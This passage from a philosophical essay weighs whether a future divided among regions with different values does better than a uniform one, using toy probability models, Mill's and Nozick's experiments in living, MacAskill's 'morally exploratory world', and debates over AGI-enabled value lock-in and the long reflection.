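The model of value also affects what kind of variety is useful. Suppose each of five regions fully achieves a different one of five goods and achieves none of the other four. The future as a whole contains all five goods, but if a region's value is the product of its scores on each good, every region scores 0. People who find the product model plausible should therefore want regions that each attempt a complete life in a different way, rather than specialize in one good.

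### Ten independent attempts

Suppose that ten equal regions of space are governed by different values. Each region has a 10 per cent chance, independently of the others, that its values are good enough for it to achieve everything it could, so more than one region can succeed. Regions that don't succeed are worthless.

On a linear view, each region that is right adds a tenth of the possible value. If ten regions each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being right, the expected value is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1, the same as for a uniform world with a 10 per cent chance of being right. But the chance that at least one region is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the uniform world.

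But variety also makes great success much less likely. The uniform world has a 10 per cent chance of achieving everything, while the ten regions have only about a 0.2 per cent chance of achieving at least half. If value is linear in the resources that people use rightly, variety reduces risk without improving the average result, as with the thousand candidates for valorium. If value instead grew with the square root of those resources, the ten regions would be worth 0.25 on average and the uniform world still 0.1.

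Even on a linear view, the average rises if people can recognize a successful region and copy it everywhere. If they always did this immediately, the expected value would be 0.65. If they recognized success only half the time and otherwise left the regions alone, it would be about 0.38. But if they copied whichever region had grown fastest, and growth were unrelated to value, the expected value would again be 0.1 and the regions would no longer vary.

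The product model gives a similar result. Half of all single futures score below 0.01, but the best of ten independent attempts has an even chance of scoring above about 0.12. The best attempt helps very little if it stays in its own tenth of the universe, and much more if the other regions adopt it.

The benefit also depends on the regions making different mistakes. Suppose a region is right only if it gets two things right. The first is an assumption that all ten regions share, perhaps that minds running on computers are conscious, which has a 20 per cent chance of being true. The second is a choice that each region makes for itself, with a 50 per cent chance of getting it right. Each region still has a 10 per cent chance of being right overall, but the chance that at least one is right falls from 65 per cent to about 20 per cent. Four regions would be enough to bring it to 19 per cent,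 and no number of extra regions could raise it above 20 per cent.

Regions that grow out of one civilisation would probably share many assumptions. Moorhouse and MacAskill list several possible mistakes that a whole civilisation could make. It might care too much about the near future and use up its resources quickly instead of slowly and more efficiently. It might never settle more than a small part of space. Or it might be broadly liberal but ban the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural, much as most countries ban recreational drugs. Ten regions that differ in religion, art and family life would have no protection against a ban that applied to all of them.

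Variety could itself be a moral mistake. If groups are free to live as they choose, some people might have short, natural human lives while others have extraordinarily long and wonderful enhanced ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that this could be a moral catastrophe if inequality is bad in itself.

### When a region turns out terrible

Suppose each region also has a 5 per cent chance of becoming horrific, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

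| | One uniform world | Ten independent regions |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the future that is right | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that at least some of it is right | 10% | 65% |
| Average share that is horrific | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that at least some of it is horrific | 5% | 40% |
| Chance that all of it is horrific | 5% | one in ten trillion |

Someone who adds up the good and subtracts the bad should be indifferent between the two columns, because the average shares are the same. Someone who most fears an entirely horrific future should choose the ten regions, and someone who wants a future with no horror at all should choose the uniform world.

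The second person's attitude follows from some of the bounded views that count good and bad things separately, though it may seem extreme. Suppose *n* star systems full of good things are worth *n*/(*n* + 1), and bad ones count in the same way with a minus sign. One good system is then worth 0.5, and all 10²² or so within reach are worth almost exactly 1. If one of them is bad, the total falls to 0.5. If ten are bad, it falls to 0.09. If bad systems count three times as much as good ones, a single bad system outweighs the good in all the others and brings the total to −0.5.

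This way of counting also changes how a small future with nothing bad in it compares with a larger one that has some bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss a choice between a future with ten units of good and one of bad, and a future with five units of good and no bad. On the formula above, the first is worth 0.41 and the second 0.83. If the bad is instead subtracted from the good before the formula is applied, the first is worth 0.90, more than the second.

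Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that there is a meaningful limit on how much bad things can count. If there were, it would be right to add any amount of misery to a world so miserable that it was already near the limit, for the sake of a small amount of good. They suggest that the least implausible bounded views may count good and bad separately and limit only the good. On such views, even smaller amounts of bad could outweigh everything else.

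A view that counts bad things separately can still favour variety. Suppose each of the ten regions is big enough to reach the limit on good if it is right, and an equal limit on bad if it is horrific. The ten regions are then worth 0.65 − 0.40 = 0.25, and the uniform world is worth 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. If the limit on bad is twice the limit on good, the ten regions are worth −0.15 and the uniform world is worth 0. The uniform world is better once the limit on bad exceeds about 1.6 times the limit on good.

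The value of the future also depends on the number of regions. With equal limits, it peaks at about 0.26 with 13 regions. With a hundred, it is less than 0.01, because the future almost certainly contains both something right and something horrific, which cancel out on this view.

### When one theory's good is another's evil

A region may be horrific on one theory because it does what another theory recommends. The division that gave 1 per cent of resources to theory A and 99 per cent to theory B was worth 0.996 only because A was indifferent to what B's supporters built. But suppose they build vast numbers of digital minds that enjoy serving their owners. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that owning a being with moral status might be wrong even if it enjoys its life and wants to do its work.

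Suppose A includes this belief, and that under A, B's use of a galaxy is exactly as bad as A's own use is good. Suppose also that under A, good and bad add up separately, with equal limits, and 1 per cent of resources is enough to reach either limit. The bad from B's 99 per cent then cancels all the good from A's 1 per cent, so the division is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.99, or about 0.40. Giving A its 1 per cent and leaving the rest of the universe empty would be better, since that is worth 0.6.

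If A's limit applies to the good minus the bad, the original division has an even lower expected value, about −0.20. But giving 50.5 per cent of resources to A and 49.5 per cent to B now works well, because the good exceeds the bad by 1 per cent of all resources, which is enough to reach A's limit. The expected value is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.495, or about 0.80. Hedging is still worthwhile, but about half the universe must go to A to offset what B's supporters do with the other half.

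### Threats between groups

The terrible regions described so far result from accidents or honest disagreements. When groups with different values share power, some may also have a reason to create terrible things on purpose. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Forethought points out that Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the result is terrible by his standards. If he gives in, she spends the resources on things he doesn't value at all.

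Threats of this kind depend on diversity among decision-makers. A dictator who founded ten thousand different societies and controlled them all would have nobody to extort. Such threats are also likely to do more damage than accidents of the same size, because the people making them choose whatever their victims find worst.

In an example from Forethought, people use 1 per cent of all resources to carry out threats. If good and bad weigh equally, the value of the future falls by only 2 percentage points, from 1 to 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. But if bad things weigh a hundred times as much, the total is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing. Some people think suffering does matter that much more than happiness. The result is the same if the two matter equally but the same resources produce a hundred times as much misery as happiness.

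People with the correct values could lose out even if nobody carries out a threat. They may be less willing than others to make threats, so they may concede a lot to groups with fewer scruples.

A law against threats would help, but Forethought doubts that every group would agree to one or that it would last. Threats could also be hard to define. Legal systems punish threats of violence, but they let Bob ask Alice for money by saying he will be sad without it, even if his sadness would distress her. Nobody knows how common serious threats would be in the distant future. There is little published research on the question, partly because publicity might make threats more likely. Forethought still recommends trying hard to prevent them, even if that requires some sacrifice.

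### Variety above an enforced minimum

One way to keep the benefits of variety and reduce the danger is to let regions differ freely as long as they all meet a minimum standard. The standard might forbid torture, slavery and carrying out threats, and a common authority would enforce it.

Suppose that enforcement reduces each region's chance of becoming horrific from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The chance that at least one of the ten regions becomes horrific falls from 40 per cent to about 5 per cent, the same as for a single uniform world. The chance that at least one region is right stays at 65 per cent.

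But a standard that applies everywhere can also cause every region to make the same mistake. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it forbids something every region needs to be right, and a 2 per cent chance that the authority becomes a tyranny and makes every region horrific. There is then a 57 per cent chance that some region is right and a 7 per cent chance that some region is horrific. On the view that counts good and bad separately with equal limits, the future is worth about 0.5, twice as much as without the minimum standard.

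These numbers are invented, but they show that the chance of tyranny matters most. On that view, the minimum is worth having as long as this chance is below about 19 per cent. On a linear view that weighs good and bad equally, it has to be below about 3 per cent. The linear view is stricter because a tyranny would ruin all ten regions, while most of the horrors that the minimum prevents would affect only one. A common authority raises the chance that all ten become horrific from one in ten trillion to 2 per cent.

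Enforcement can also do harm without becoming tyrannical. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a society could be so anxious to avoid moral error that it becomes overbearing and paranoid and stifles the freedom and openness that moral progress needs. To prevent torture in a distant star system, the enforcing authority would have to know what happens there. If minds can run on any large computer, it might have to inspect every computer.

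People would also have to agree on what the minimum forbids. Nearly everyone would include torture. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that on many moral views, the present world is already a catastrophe, for different reasons. Opponents of abortion object to the more than 70 million abortions performed each year, environmentalists to the destruction of ecosystems, and people who care about animals to farms where tens of billions of animals live in misery. If each group could add its own item, the minimum might forbid most of the ways of life that made the future varied. If it included only what nearly everyone condemns, it would miss any wrong that most people don't yet recognize, just as a minimum that most people in 1700 could have accepted would probably have allowed slavery.

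## Does variety help people find out what is valuable?

John Newton worked in the slave trade without moral scruples, although he was deeply religious. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts that he came to look back on this work with horror only later in life, when the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge the trade seriously. If people can discover moral errors as large as his, and seeing many ways of life helps them do it, then variety both limits the damage from a mistaken idea of the good and helps people replace that idea with a better one.

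### Experiments in living

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should be free to try "different experiments of living" at their own risk, as long as they don't injure anyone else. He reasoned that because people are fallible and most of their truths are only half-truths, they need to compare ways of life as well as opinions. He accepted customs as some evidence of what earlier generations learned, but thought those generations might have had too narrow an experience or misread it, and that what suited them might not suit someone with a different character.

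Mill admitted that only a few people's experiments would improve on established practice if others adopted them, but he thought those few people were indispensable. He also credited Europe's progress to the very different paths its nations and classes had taken. In his account, each wanted to force the others onto its own path, but none succeeded for long, so in time each accepted some of the good that the others had found. Europe's example is weak evidence, because Europe differed from other places in many other ways, and progress in things like machinery shows little about what is valuable.

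The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson found a more direct example in Mill's own life. Her 1991 paper, which Schliesser (2024) describes in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, treats Mill's upbringing as a test of a conception of the good. Mill's father raised him on the ideas of Jeremy Bentham, who judged everything by the pleasure and pain it produced. As a young man Mill fell into a depression that Bentham's theories could not remedy, and Anderson reads this as evidence against them. A conception of the good passes such a test if the person finds it compelling and it explains both the crisis and the recovery.

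Whole societies can run experiments too. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, points out that Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all experimented with systems of free labour after abolishing slavery. The freed people disputed the terms, and these disputes shaped how their societies understood freedom. Anderson argues that people are more likely to correct systematic moral biases when everyone affected can help design such experiments and interpret the results.

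Robert Owen's experiment at New Lanark, a Scottish mill village that he ran in the early nineteenth century, didn't meet this condition. Owen housed and educated his workers, made large profits, and concluded that his principles applied to "all times, persons, and circumstances". But he shared no data, and Schliesser notes that the village taught its children those principles from a very early age. The profits suggest that healthy, educated workers were productive, but they don't show that the villagers lived well. The villagers' approval wouldn't have shown that either, because they had been taught to approve of Owen's principles.

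### Communities that people can leave

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes a society that could run many experiments at once. A minimal state protects people from force, theft and fraud and does little else. Anyone can found a community on whatever principles they like and try to attract members, who are free to leave. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) quotes his claim that there is no reason to think one community "will serve as ideal for all people".

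Nozick compares two ways of finding a good society. Planners can design one, which requires them to know in advance what a good society is like. Or people can try many communities and abandon or change the ones they dislike, which only requires them to recognise defects when they live with them. Founders of new communities can then improve on the ones that survive. They can also revive an abandoned idea when circumstances change, whereas biological evolution can't easily bring back a lost mutation.

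As Bader points out in *The framework for utopia*, this argument about learning is only a fallback for Nozick, who thinks different communities are best for different people. He offers it to readers who believe that one kind of community is best for everyone, because even they need some way to find out which kind it is. Variety doesn't matter in itself in Nozick's framework. If everyone came to want the same kind of community, there should be only that kind. The framework therefore protects openness, and it produces variety only as long as people want different things.

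### A morally exploratory world

MacAskill proposes something similar for the whole world in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He calls for a "morally exploratory world", which Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* describes as one that keeps its options open to avoid locking in values. He wants political experiments, such as charter cities with their own laws. Quillette's *The Problem with Longtermism* (2022) quotes a passage in which he imagines Marxist, environmentalist and anarchist cities whose results people could compare. He also wants cultural diversity, free speech so that better ideas can spread, and fairly free migration so that people can move to societies they think are better.

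MacAskill asks for all this because he doubts that today's values are the right ones, and he wants people to make as much moral progress as possible before anything becomes permanent. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes his suggestion that it would be worth spending many centuries working out what a flourishing society would be before spreading across the stars. He relies on reason, reflection and empathy to improve people's views, and he stresses that having more children or a faster-growing economy doesn't make a society morally superior. He also considers international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, which go well beyond what Nozick's minimal state could enforce.

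Reason observes that the recent gains in health, wealth and morals came only after the rise of free speech, free markets, religious tolerance and the rule of law. The timing fits MacAskill's argument, but so many things changed together that it is hard to tell how much variety contributed. Quillette objects to using cities as laboratories. That objection is strongest where residents can't leave, or where someone else judges the results, as at New Lanark.

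### From a way of life to a moral lesson

For variety to improve people's values, somebody has to try a way of life, others have to observe how it turns out, the result has to bear on a moral question, and people elsewhere have to be able to adopt what worked. If each step has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the whole process has a 13 per cent chance. In the earlier example of waiting to find out which theory is true, delay was worthwhile only if the chance of learning was above one in six, or about 17 per cent. The process would just pass that threshold if each step had a 65 per cent chance, which would bring the total to about 18 per cent.

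The steps are more likely to succeed for some moral questions than for others. Experiments could plausibly show whether people find a life without striving satisfying. In his *Autobiography* (1873), Mill recalls asking himself in the autumn of 1826 whether he would be happy if every reform he was working for happened at once. He realized he would not, and felt he had nothing left to live for. He also wondered whether, if reformers made everyone free and comfortable, the pleasures of life would "cease to be pleasures" without struggle. His gloom began to lift within about six months, and he came to believe that most people find happiness only by aiming at something else.

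One man's depression can't settle this. Mill was already in "a dull state of nerves" when he asked himself the question, so his mood may have produced the answer. He also only imagined a world with nothing left to reform. He later found relief in Wordsworth's poems about mountains and rural life, a pleasure that doesn't seem to need struggle.

Rich communities could run a better test. Some could give their members every comfort and no necessary work, while others kept difficult projects that members had to carry out themselves. If people need to strive, those in the comfortable communities should become bored, invent hardships or leave, and most people who have lived in both kinds should prefer the demanding kind. Outsiders could observe the results within a lifetime and copy whichever kind they liked.

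The main difficulty is that people adapt to what they have. Mill complained that under strong customs, people no longer have any inclination except for what is customary. Suppose a comfortable community is 90 per cent likely to report that it is satisfied if a life without striving really is satisfying, and 30 per cent likely if it isn't. If it does report satisfaction, someone who began at even odds should become 75 per cent confident that such a life is satisfying. But if people adapt so well that the community would be 80 per cent likely to report satisfaction even when its members were missing something important, the same report should raise confidence only to 53 per cent. People who have lived both with and without striving can give better evidence, though those who choose to move from one life to the other may not be typical.

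A commenter on Schliesser's essay objects that experiments can only show how to reach a goal, never which goal is right. Someone who values achievement for its own sake could accept all the results about comfortable communities and still think their contented members were wasting their lives. Mill's case partly supports the objection, since he writes that he never stopped believing happiness is the goal of life. But he also came to count the cultivation of a person's inner life among the "prime necessities of human well-being", so the crisis changed his idea of what a good life requires.

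### Is a larger population better?

Experiments are much less useful for deciding whether a larger population is better. Suppose a small settlement has a million people at a welfare level of 10, and a large one has ten million people at a level of 8. Total utilitarians prefer the large settlement, because its total welfare is 80 million rather than 10 million. Average utilitarians prefer the small one. Everyone can see the results, and anyone can copy either settlement. But the two sides agree about every measurement and make the same predictions about how people will behave, so no result should make either side less confident.

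Migration could even mislead them. Many people would try to move to the small settlement because they would rather live at 10 than at 8, but this only shows which settlement is better for people who already exist. The disagreement is about the nine million extra people. As Forethought notes in *Convergence and Compromise*, people who don't exist can't complain about not existing. For example, if the American fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the United States would now have more than a billion people. A total utilitarian might regard the smaller population as an enormous loss, but the people who were never born can't campaign about it.

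People could still observe the settlements to learn relevant facts, such as whether crowding makes life worse. They can also make progress on population ethics by finding contradictions in each other's theories. This requires thinkers who disagree, but it may not require many different ways of life.

The same difficulty arises whenever those affected can't speak for themselves. Freed slaves could dispute the terms of their labour, but the roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day can't organise or strike, and digital minds that enjoyed serving their owners wouldn't want to. Anderson's condition is that everyone affected should take part, but chickens can't, and contented digital minds might take part without correcting the mistake.

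### Why some ways of life spread

Even if an experiment has a clear result, the better way of life may not spread. Suppose two communities each start with a thousand people, and the better one grows by 1 per cent a year while the worse one grows by 2 per cent. After 500 years, over 99 per cent of people live in the worse community. But if 0.5 per cent of the worse community's members move to the better one each year, the two stay about the same size. If 1 per cent move each year, over 85 per cent of people live in the better community by then.

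A little migration can therefore make up for slower growth, but only if people can tell which community is better and can move there. Bader lists reasons why people might stay in a community they wouldn't otherwise choose, including the cost of moving, false beliefs about the alternatives and weakness of will. A community could also pass Nozick's test by brainwashing its members into wanting to stay.

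Growth might sometimes favour good values. Forethought suggests that people who care about future generations may save more and have more children, so their values could eventually control most resources. But patient people can also be selfish or devoted to a mistaken ideology.

Values also spread through pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Liberal values may also have spread for reasons that have little to do with whether they are correct. They might have spread by chance, they might suit industrial economies, or countries that trade with each other might have an incentive to conform. People judge the past by the values they have now, so history would tend to look like moral progress whichever way values had changed.

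On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether a long period of reflection might undo moral progress if that progress had been a lucky random walk. MacAskill replied that it isn't a random walk in general, because moral arguments influence what people believe, though he thinks they are only "a weak force". In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far. The migration example suggests that a weak force can be enough if it always pushes in the same direction, but a force of less than about half a per cent a year would be outweighed by a one-point difference in growth.

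### Would people come to agree?

Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start in the same place and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. People today agree as much as they do partly because they have reflected so little. They may disagree much more once they have reflected for longer and can redesign their own minds.

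Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. *Convergence and Compromise* accepts that people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs if realism is correct, but argues that they may not act on them, since the truth could be far from anything they want. If moral beliefs don't necessarily motivate people, they could learn the truth and ignore it, and if such beliefs do motivate them, they might avoid learning truths that would require sacrifices. Variety could then produce moral knowledge that nobody uses. The seriousness of this problem depends on how far the moral truth is from what people want, which nobody can know in advance.

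Moral antirealists deny that there are moral truths independent of what people think or want. Subjectivists, for example, think that what is best depends on what a person wants, or would want after some ideal process of reflection. Forethought argues that people would choose different processes, because they disagree about how far to trust their intuitions and how far to move from their original views, so they would have little reason to expect to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of brain produces them most efficiently. If the best uses of resources are very specific, each could lose most of what they value because of a small disagreement like this.

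What people could learn is less obvious if there is no moral truth. If the best outcome for a person is whatever they prefer now, they can learn how to get it but can't discover that they should have wanted something else. If it is what they would want after more experience and thought, they can be badly wrong about it, as Mill seems to have discovered in his crisis. Other people's experiments are then informative to the extent that those people are similar. Mill wrote that nobody can get a coat or boots that fit unless they are made to measure or there is a whole warehouse to choose from, and he doubted that fitting a person with a life was easier. Antirealists therefore still have a reason to want variety, but they should expect it to help people choose their own lives more than it helps them agree on what to do with distant galaxies.

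If reflection drives views apart, variety is less likely to lead everyone to a single answer. But the conclusions a culture reaches would then depend heavily on the views it started with, which is a reason not to let one culture do the reflecting for everybody.

### People who don't want to explore

Some people don't want to experiment with their values. MacAskill hopes that "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory" values will guide the future. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, objects that preserving a plurality of values is different from accepting that moral disagreement is deeply entrenched. Accepting it means tolerating people who are closed-minded or unwilling to take moral risks. Some of MacAskill's proposals, such as his views on human enhancement, may violate these people's consciences. Neither living nor future people have authorised him and his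 allies to legislate for humanity, and Schliesser expects indignation and political resistance if MacAskill and his allies don't take such disagreement seriously.

MacAskill's defenders could reply that a world can be exploratory even if many of its communities aren't. A monastery that has kept the same rule for a thousand years is an experiment outsiders can learn from, even if its monks aren't curious about anyone else. Bader explains that under Nozick's framework, even people who think everyone should live as they do can form their own community, provided they don't force others to join.

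This answers the complaint about closed-minded people better than the one about conscience. Someone who thinks creating a certain kind of mind is an abomination won't be reassured to hear that it is happening in another star system. Free speech and the right to leave also aren't neutral between ways of life. A community that believes its children will be damned if they leave may see a guaranteed right to leave as an attack on its faith. An exploratory world could let such communities shut out other ideas, and outsiders could still watch how they lived. But members who had never been able to compare their lives with others would be poor judges of whether those lives were good.

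## Can the future be kept open without fixing something in place?

Experiments in living are useful only while people can still act on the results. So far nobody has been able to take that ability away for long. Hitler's Reich, which he meant to last a thousand years, lasted twelve. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists the things that have ended regimes: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, new technologies that favour different values, and rebellion. It argues that none of these would necessarily threaten a regime with no rivals and with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

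### How a regime could become permanent

The rulers would first have to record what they wanted. Written constitutions leave many cases undecided, but an AI could learn the rulers' aims in detail and apply them to cases nobody had foreseen. The rulers could store copies of this AI in many places and compare them regularly. If each copy of an instruction has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted between checks, going by the majority of three copies cuts the chance of error to about 0.03 per cent, and using five cuts it to about 0.001 per cent. This works only if the copies fail independently, so a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could still destroy them all.

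An AI that keeps learning might also change its aims. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, suggests reloading the original AI now and then to check the newer ones, as if Americans could still ask Madison and Hamilton what their constitution means. Finnveden and colleagues add that a very cautious regime could ban any reasoning that might change its values, even if that ended progress in philosophy. It could also prevent generals from leading a coup by relying on AI soldiers and police that obey only the constitution.

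Rulers might also last much longer. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training a close AI imitation of himself, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Rulers who could design the next generation wouldn't need a secret police, because they could create citizens who sincerely approved of them. Even without a dictator, if people gave every new being the moral views of the day, younger generations would no longer bring in different ones. A religious zealot who could edit their own mind might choose to make themselves incapable of doubt.

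It isn't clear how much difference longer lives would make on their own. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite Anders Sandberg's finding that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

Space settlement could make a division of power permanent even if nobody ruled everything. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, because they are so far apart and defenders could surround themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever an attacker wanted. Whoever first held a star system could keep it. This could happen soon after AGI arrives. Forethought estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to every galaxy within reach, would take only minutes or hours of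 the Sun's total energy output.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply that first owners rarely stay dominant. Rockefeller and Carnegie began with enormous advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today, because owners trade and rivals invent substitutes. Trade would probably change who held the stars too. But what people can buy depends on what they already own, so the initial division of the stars would still influence who ended up with them, and an owner who wanted a galaxy left empty for religious reasons might refuse to sell it at any price.

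A group that wanted permanent power wouldn't need all this technology at the start. It might use ten secure years to secure another twenty, and use those to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in its first term. If that chance stays the same every term, the government has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten terms, and it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the chance halves each term, the government has an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

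*AGI and Lock-in* discusses what a regime could do but says little about how likely that is. Goldstein and Salib point out that no institution has ever had the uncontested military and economic dominance that the argument depends on, and they don't see why people in a liberal democracy would agree to create one. MacAskill answers that AI progress could become so fast that a country with a small lead would soon be far ahead of everyone else.

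In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson doubts that such a lead is likely. He adds that immortality doesn't keep values stable, since firms, cities and nations can outlive any person and yet their values often change. *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, by a writer who thinks this century may decide the long-term future, concedes that its author's earlier treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". The disagreement is therefore mostly about politics. If several powers of similar strength survive the arrival of AGI, permanent rule by one of them looks unlikely, but a permanent division of space still looks plausible.

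### Do the effects of our choices wash out?

Some critics doubt that anything short of extinction could have a predictable effect on the distant future. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Thorstad describes studies of bombed cities in Japan and Vietnam that found no detectable effect on population, poverty or consumption half a century later. Other studies have found lasting effects of past events, but they are few, and some have alternative explanations. This evidence is stronger for material losses than for changes in who rules, because a regime that designed its own citizens could change what people wanted, while the people who rebuilt the bombed cities still wanted cities.

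Schwitzgebel argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that nobody can justifiably think that anything we can do now will have more than a negligible good influence a billion years from now. We can't even justifiably think that a nuclear war would be more likely to have bad effects than good ones on that timescale, because its survivors might be so shaken that they guarded against extinction much better than people do today. Someone could accept this and still want to keep the next few thousand years open, but their case could not rely on the enormous numbers that come from counting galaxies.

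Tarsney notes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that a difference lasts only if both the state people bring about and the state they would otherwise have been in persist. Suppose a world with a rule against permanent rulers has a 1 per cent chance each century of losing the rule, and a world without it has a 1 per cent chance each century of adopting it. Adopting the rule today then adds about 50 centuries of protection on average. If the world without the rule instead had a 5 per cent chance of adopting it each century, even an unbreakable rule would add only about 20 centuries, because people would probably have adopted it anyway.

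MacAskill replies to the critics that history has been unpredictable for reasons that may not last. Rulers die, rivals invade and inventions upset the social order, but advanced technology could end all three. A roulette ball also moves unpredictably, yet it always settles in one slot. Finnveden and colleagues add that even a small yearly chance of entering a permanent state makes entering one almost certain eventually. A chance of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to 63 per cent over a thousand years and 99 per cent over five thousand.

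That calculation assumes permanent states are possible and the yearly chance doesn't fall. Hanson thinks even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years, and *AGI and Lock-in* also describes aliens as the most likely disruption to an otherwise permanent regime. But a regime that lasted only a million years could settle every question about value that preserving diversity is meant to leave open.

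### The lock-in paradox

If the world is likely to close eventually, people who want to keep it open need protections that are hard to remove. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox", because people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. In a passage that Schliesser quotes, MacAskill adds that if lock-in is coming either way, people should push for it to favour open-minded values over narrow-minded ones.

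Suppose that in each century an unprotected world has a 3 per cent chance of falling under a permanent tyranny and a 1 per cent chance of reaching a permanent settlement that people would endorse after full reflection. Whichever comes first is final, so the world has a 75 per cent chance of ending in tyranny. A rule that cut the risk of tyranny to 0.5 per cent a century would reduce that chance to about 33 per cent. But somebody has to enforce the rule, and if the enforcers have a 0.5 per cent chance each century of becoming tyrants themselves, the chance of ending in tyranny rises to 50 per cent. If they have a 2.5 per cent chance, it returns to 75 per cent, the same as without the rule.

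In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill wants to limit competition between cultures so that the most aggressive one doesn't win. Hanson's main objection is that the book overlooks the danger from enforcers. He argues that any central power able to limit this competition could also freeze values, probably much faster than competition would. MacAskill has since acknowledged part of this in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, which says that world institutions might last longer because they have no outside competitors, and that a minimal set of shared moral norms could grow into a much fuller lock-in.

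Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that is stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It would fix the procedure and leave the result open, though it might also make a few results permanent, such as basic human rights or a ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. But a fixed procedure can stop working. Goldstein and Salib note that AIs who could easily reproduce might break a voting system, since whoever could create the most voters would win. People would therefore need some way to change the procedure too, and a would-be tyrant could try to use it.

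### What the proposals would fix

Toby Ord and William MacAskill proposed a "long reflection", a period in which people are safe from catastrophe and debate what the best society would be before they do anything irreversible. The proposal leaves the conclusion of that debate open, but it requires the safety and the delay to be fixed in place. It doesn't settle who would stop a country or company that wanted to begin colonizing space before the debate ended.

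Goldstein and Salib argue that a long reflection might require illiberal policies. Economic growth brings radical change, and an economy growing at 3 per cent a year becomes more than 350 times larger in two centuries. People would have to prevent changes of that size in order to spend 200 years preparing for them. A defender could say that only irreversible steps have to wait and that people can get rich in the meantime. This reply is reasonable for ordinary growth, but delaying irreversible steps still requires a ban on settling other star systems, and probably limits on AI.

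Goldstein and Salib also consider two milder versions. In the first, liberal societies have perhaps been carrying out a long reflection for centuries already, but then it is unclear what the proposal adds. In the second, people ask a superintelligent AI to do the reflecting, perhaps in an hour. This would be illiberal if they had to obey its conclusions, and the AI might persuade hardly anyone if it could only argue for them in public.

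The long reflection is one form that MacAskill's broader idea of "viatopia" could take. Forethought's *Viatopia*, which he published in January 2026, describes a society that is on track for a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. He contrasts this with aiming directly at a utopia, which has a bad record, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which helps little when many huge problems arrive together. Drawing on John Rawls's idea of goods that people want whatever else they want, he lists things that would help a society pursue almost any goal, including wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He also wants a wide range of possible futures, debates in which better arguments tend to win, and enough stability that no one could easily overturn these arrangements. He leaves the institutions that would provide all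 this to later work.

In a short response, Charbel Raphael welcomes viatopia as a shared goal but thinks the hard part is getting people to share it, since shared values usually emerge from history rather than design. Goldstein and Salib criticise the formal definition, under which a viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. They imagine a small group of well-meaning people who could seize power and end democracy. The coup has a 20 per cent chance of producing a society worth 50 per cent of the maximum and otherwise produces nothing of value, so its expected value is 10 per cent. Keeping democracy would certainly produce a society worth 45 per cent. Democracy is therefore much the better choice, but only the coup could produce a society that meets the definition of a viatopia.

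MacAskill could answer that viatopia describes a good position to be in, and that people should still choose between plans by their expected value. But then it matters little whether a society is just above the 50 per cent line or just below it. The formal definition also doesn't require openness. In the example with 60 per cent confidence in theory A, a world irrevocably committed to A's best future has an expected value of 60 per cent and would count as viatopia. Only the informal description of viatopia as a waystation excludes such a world.

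Explicitly temporary commitments are more modest. *How to Make the Future Better* proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people reauthorize them, perhaps after 20 years. The deadline could also be set as an amount of computation, in case fast AIs could get through centuries of debate in those 20 years. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years, because he believed the earth belongs to the living. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders signed interim agreements, began to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Starting with temporary agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

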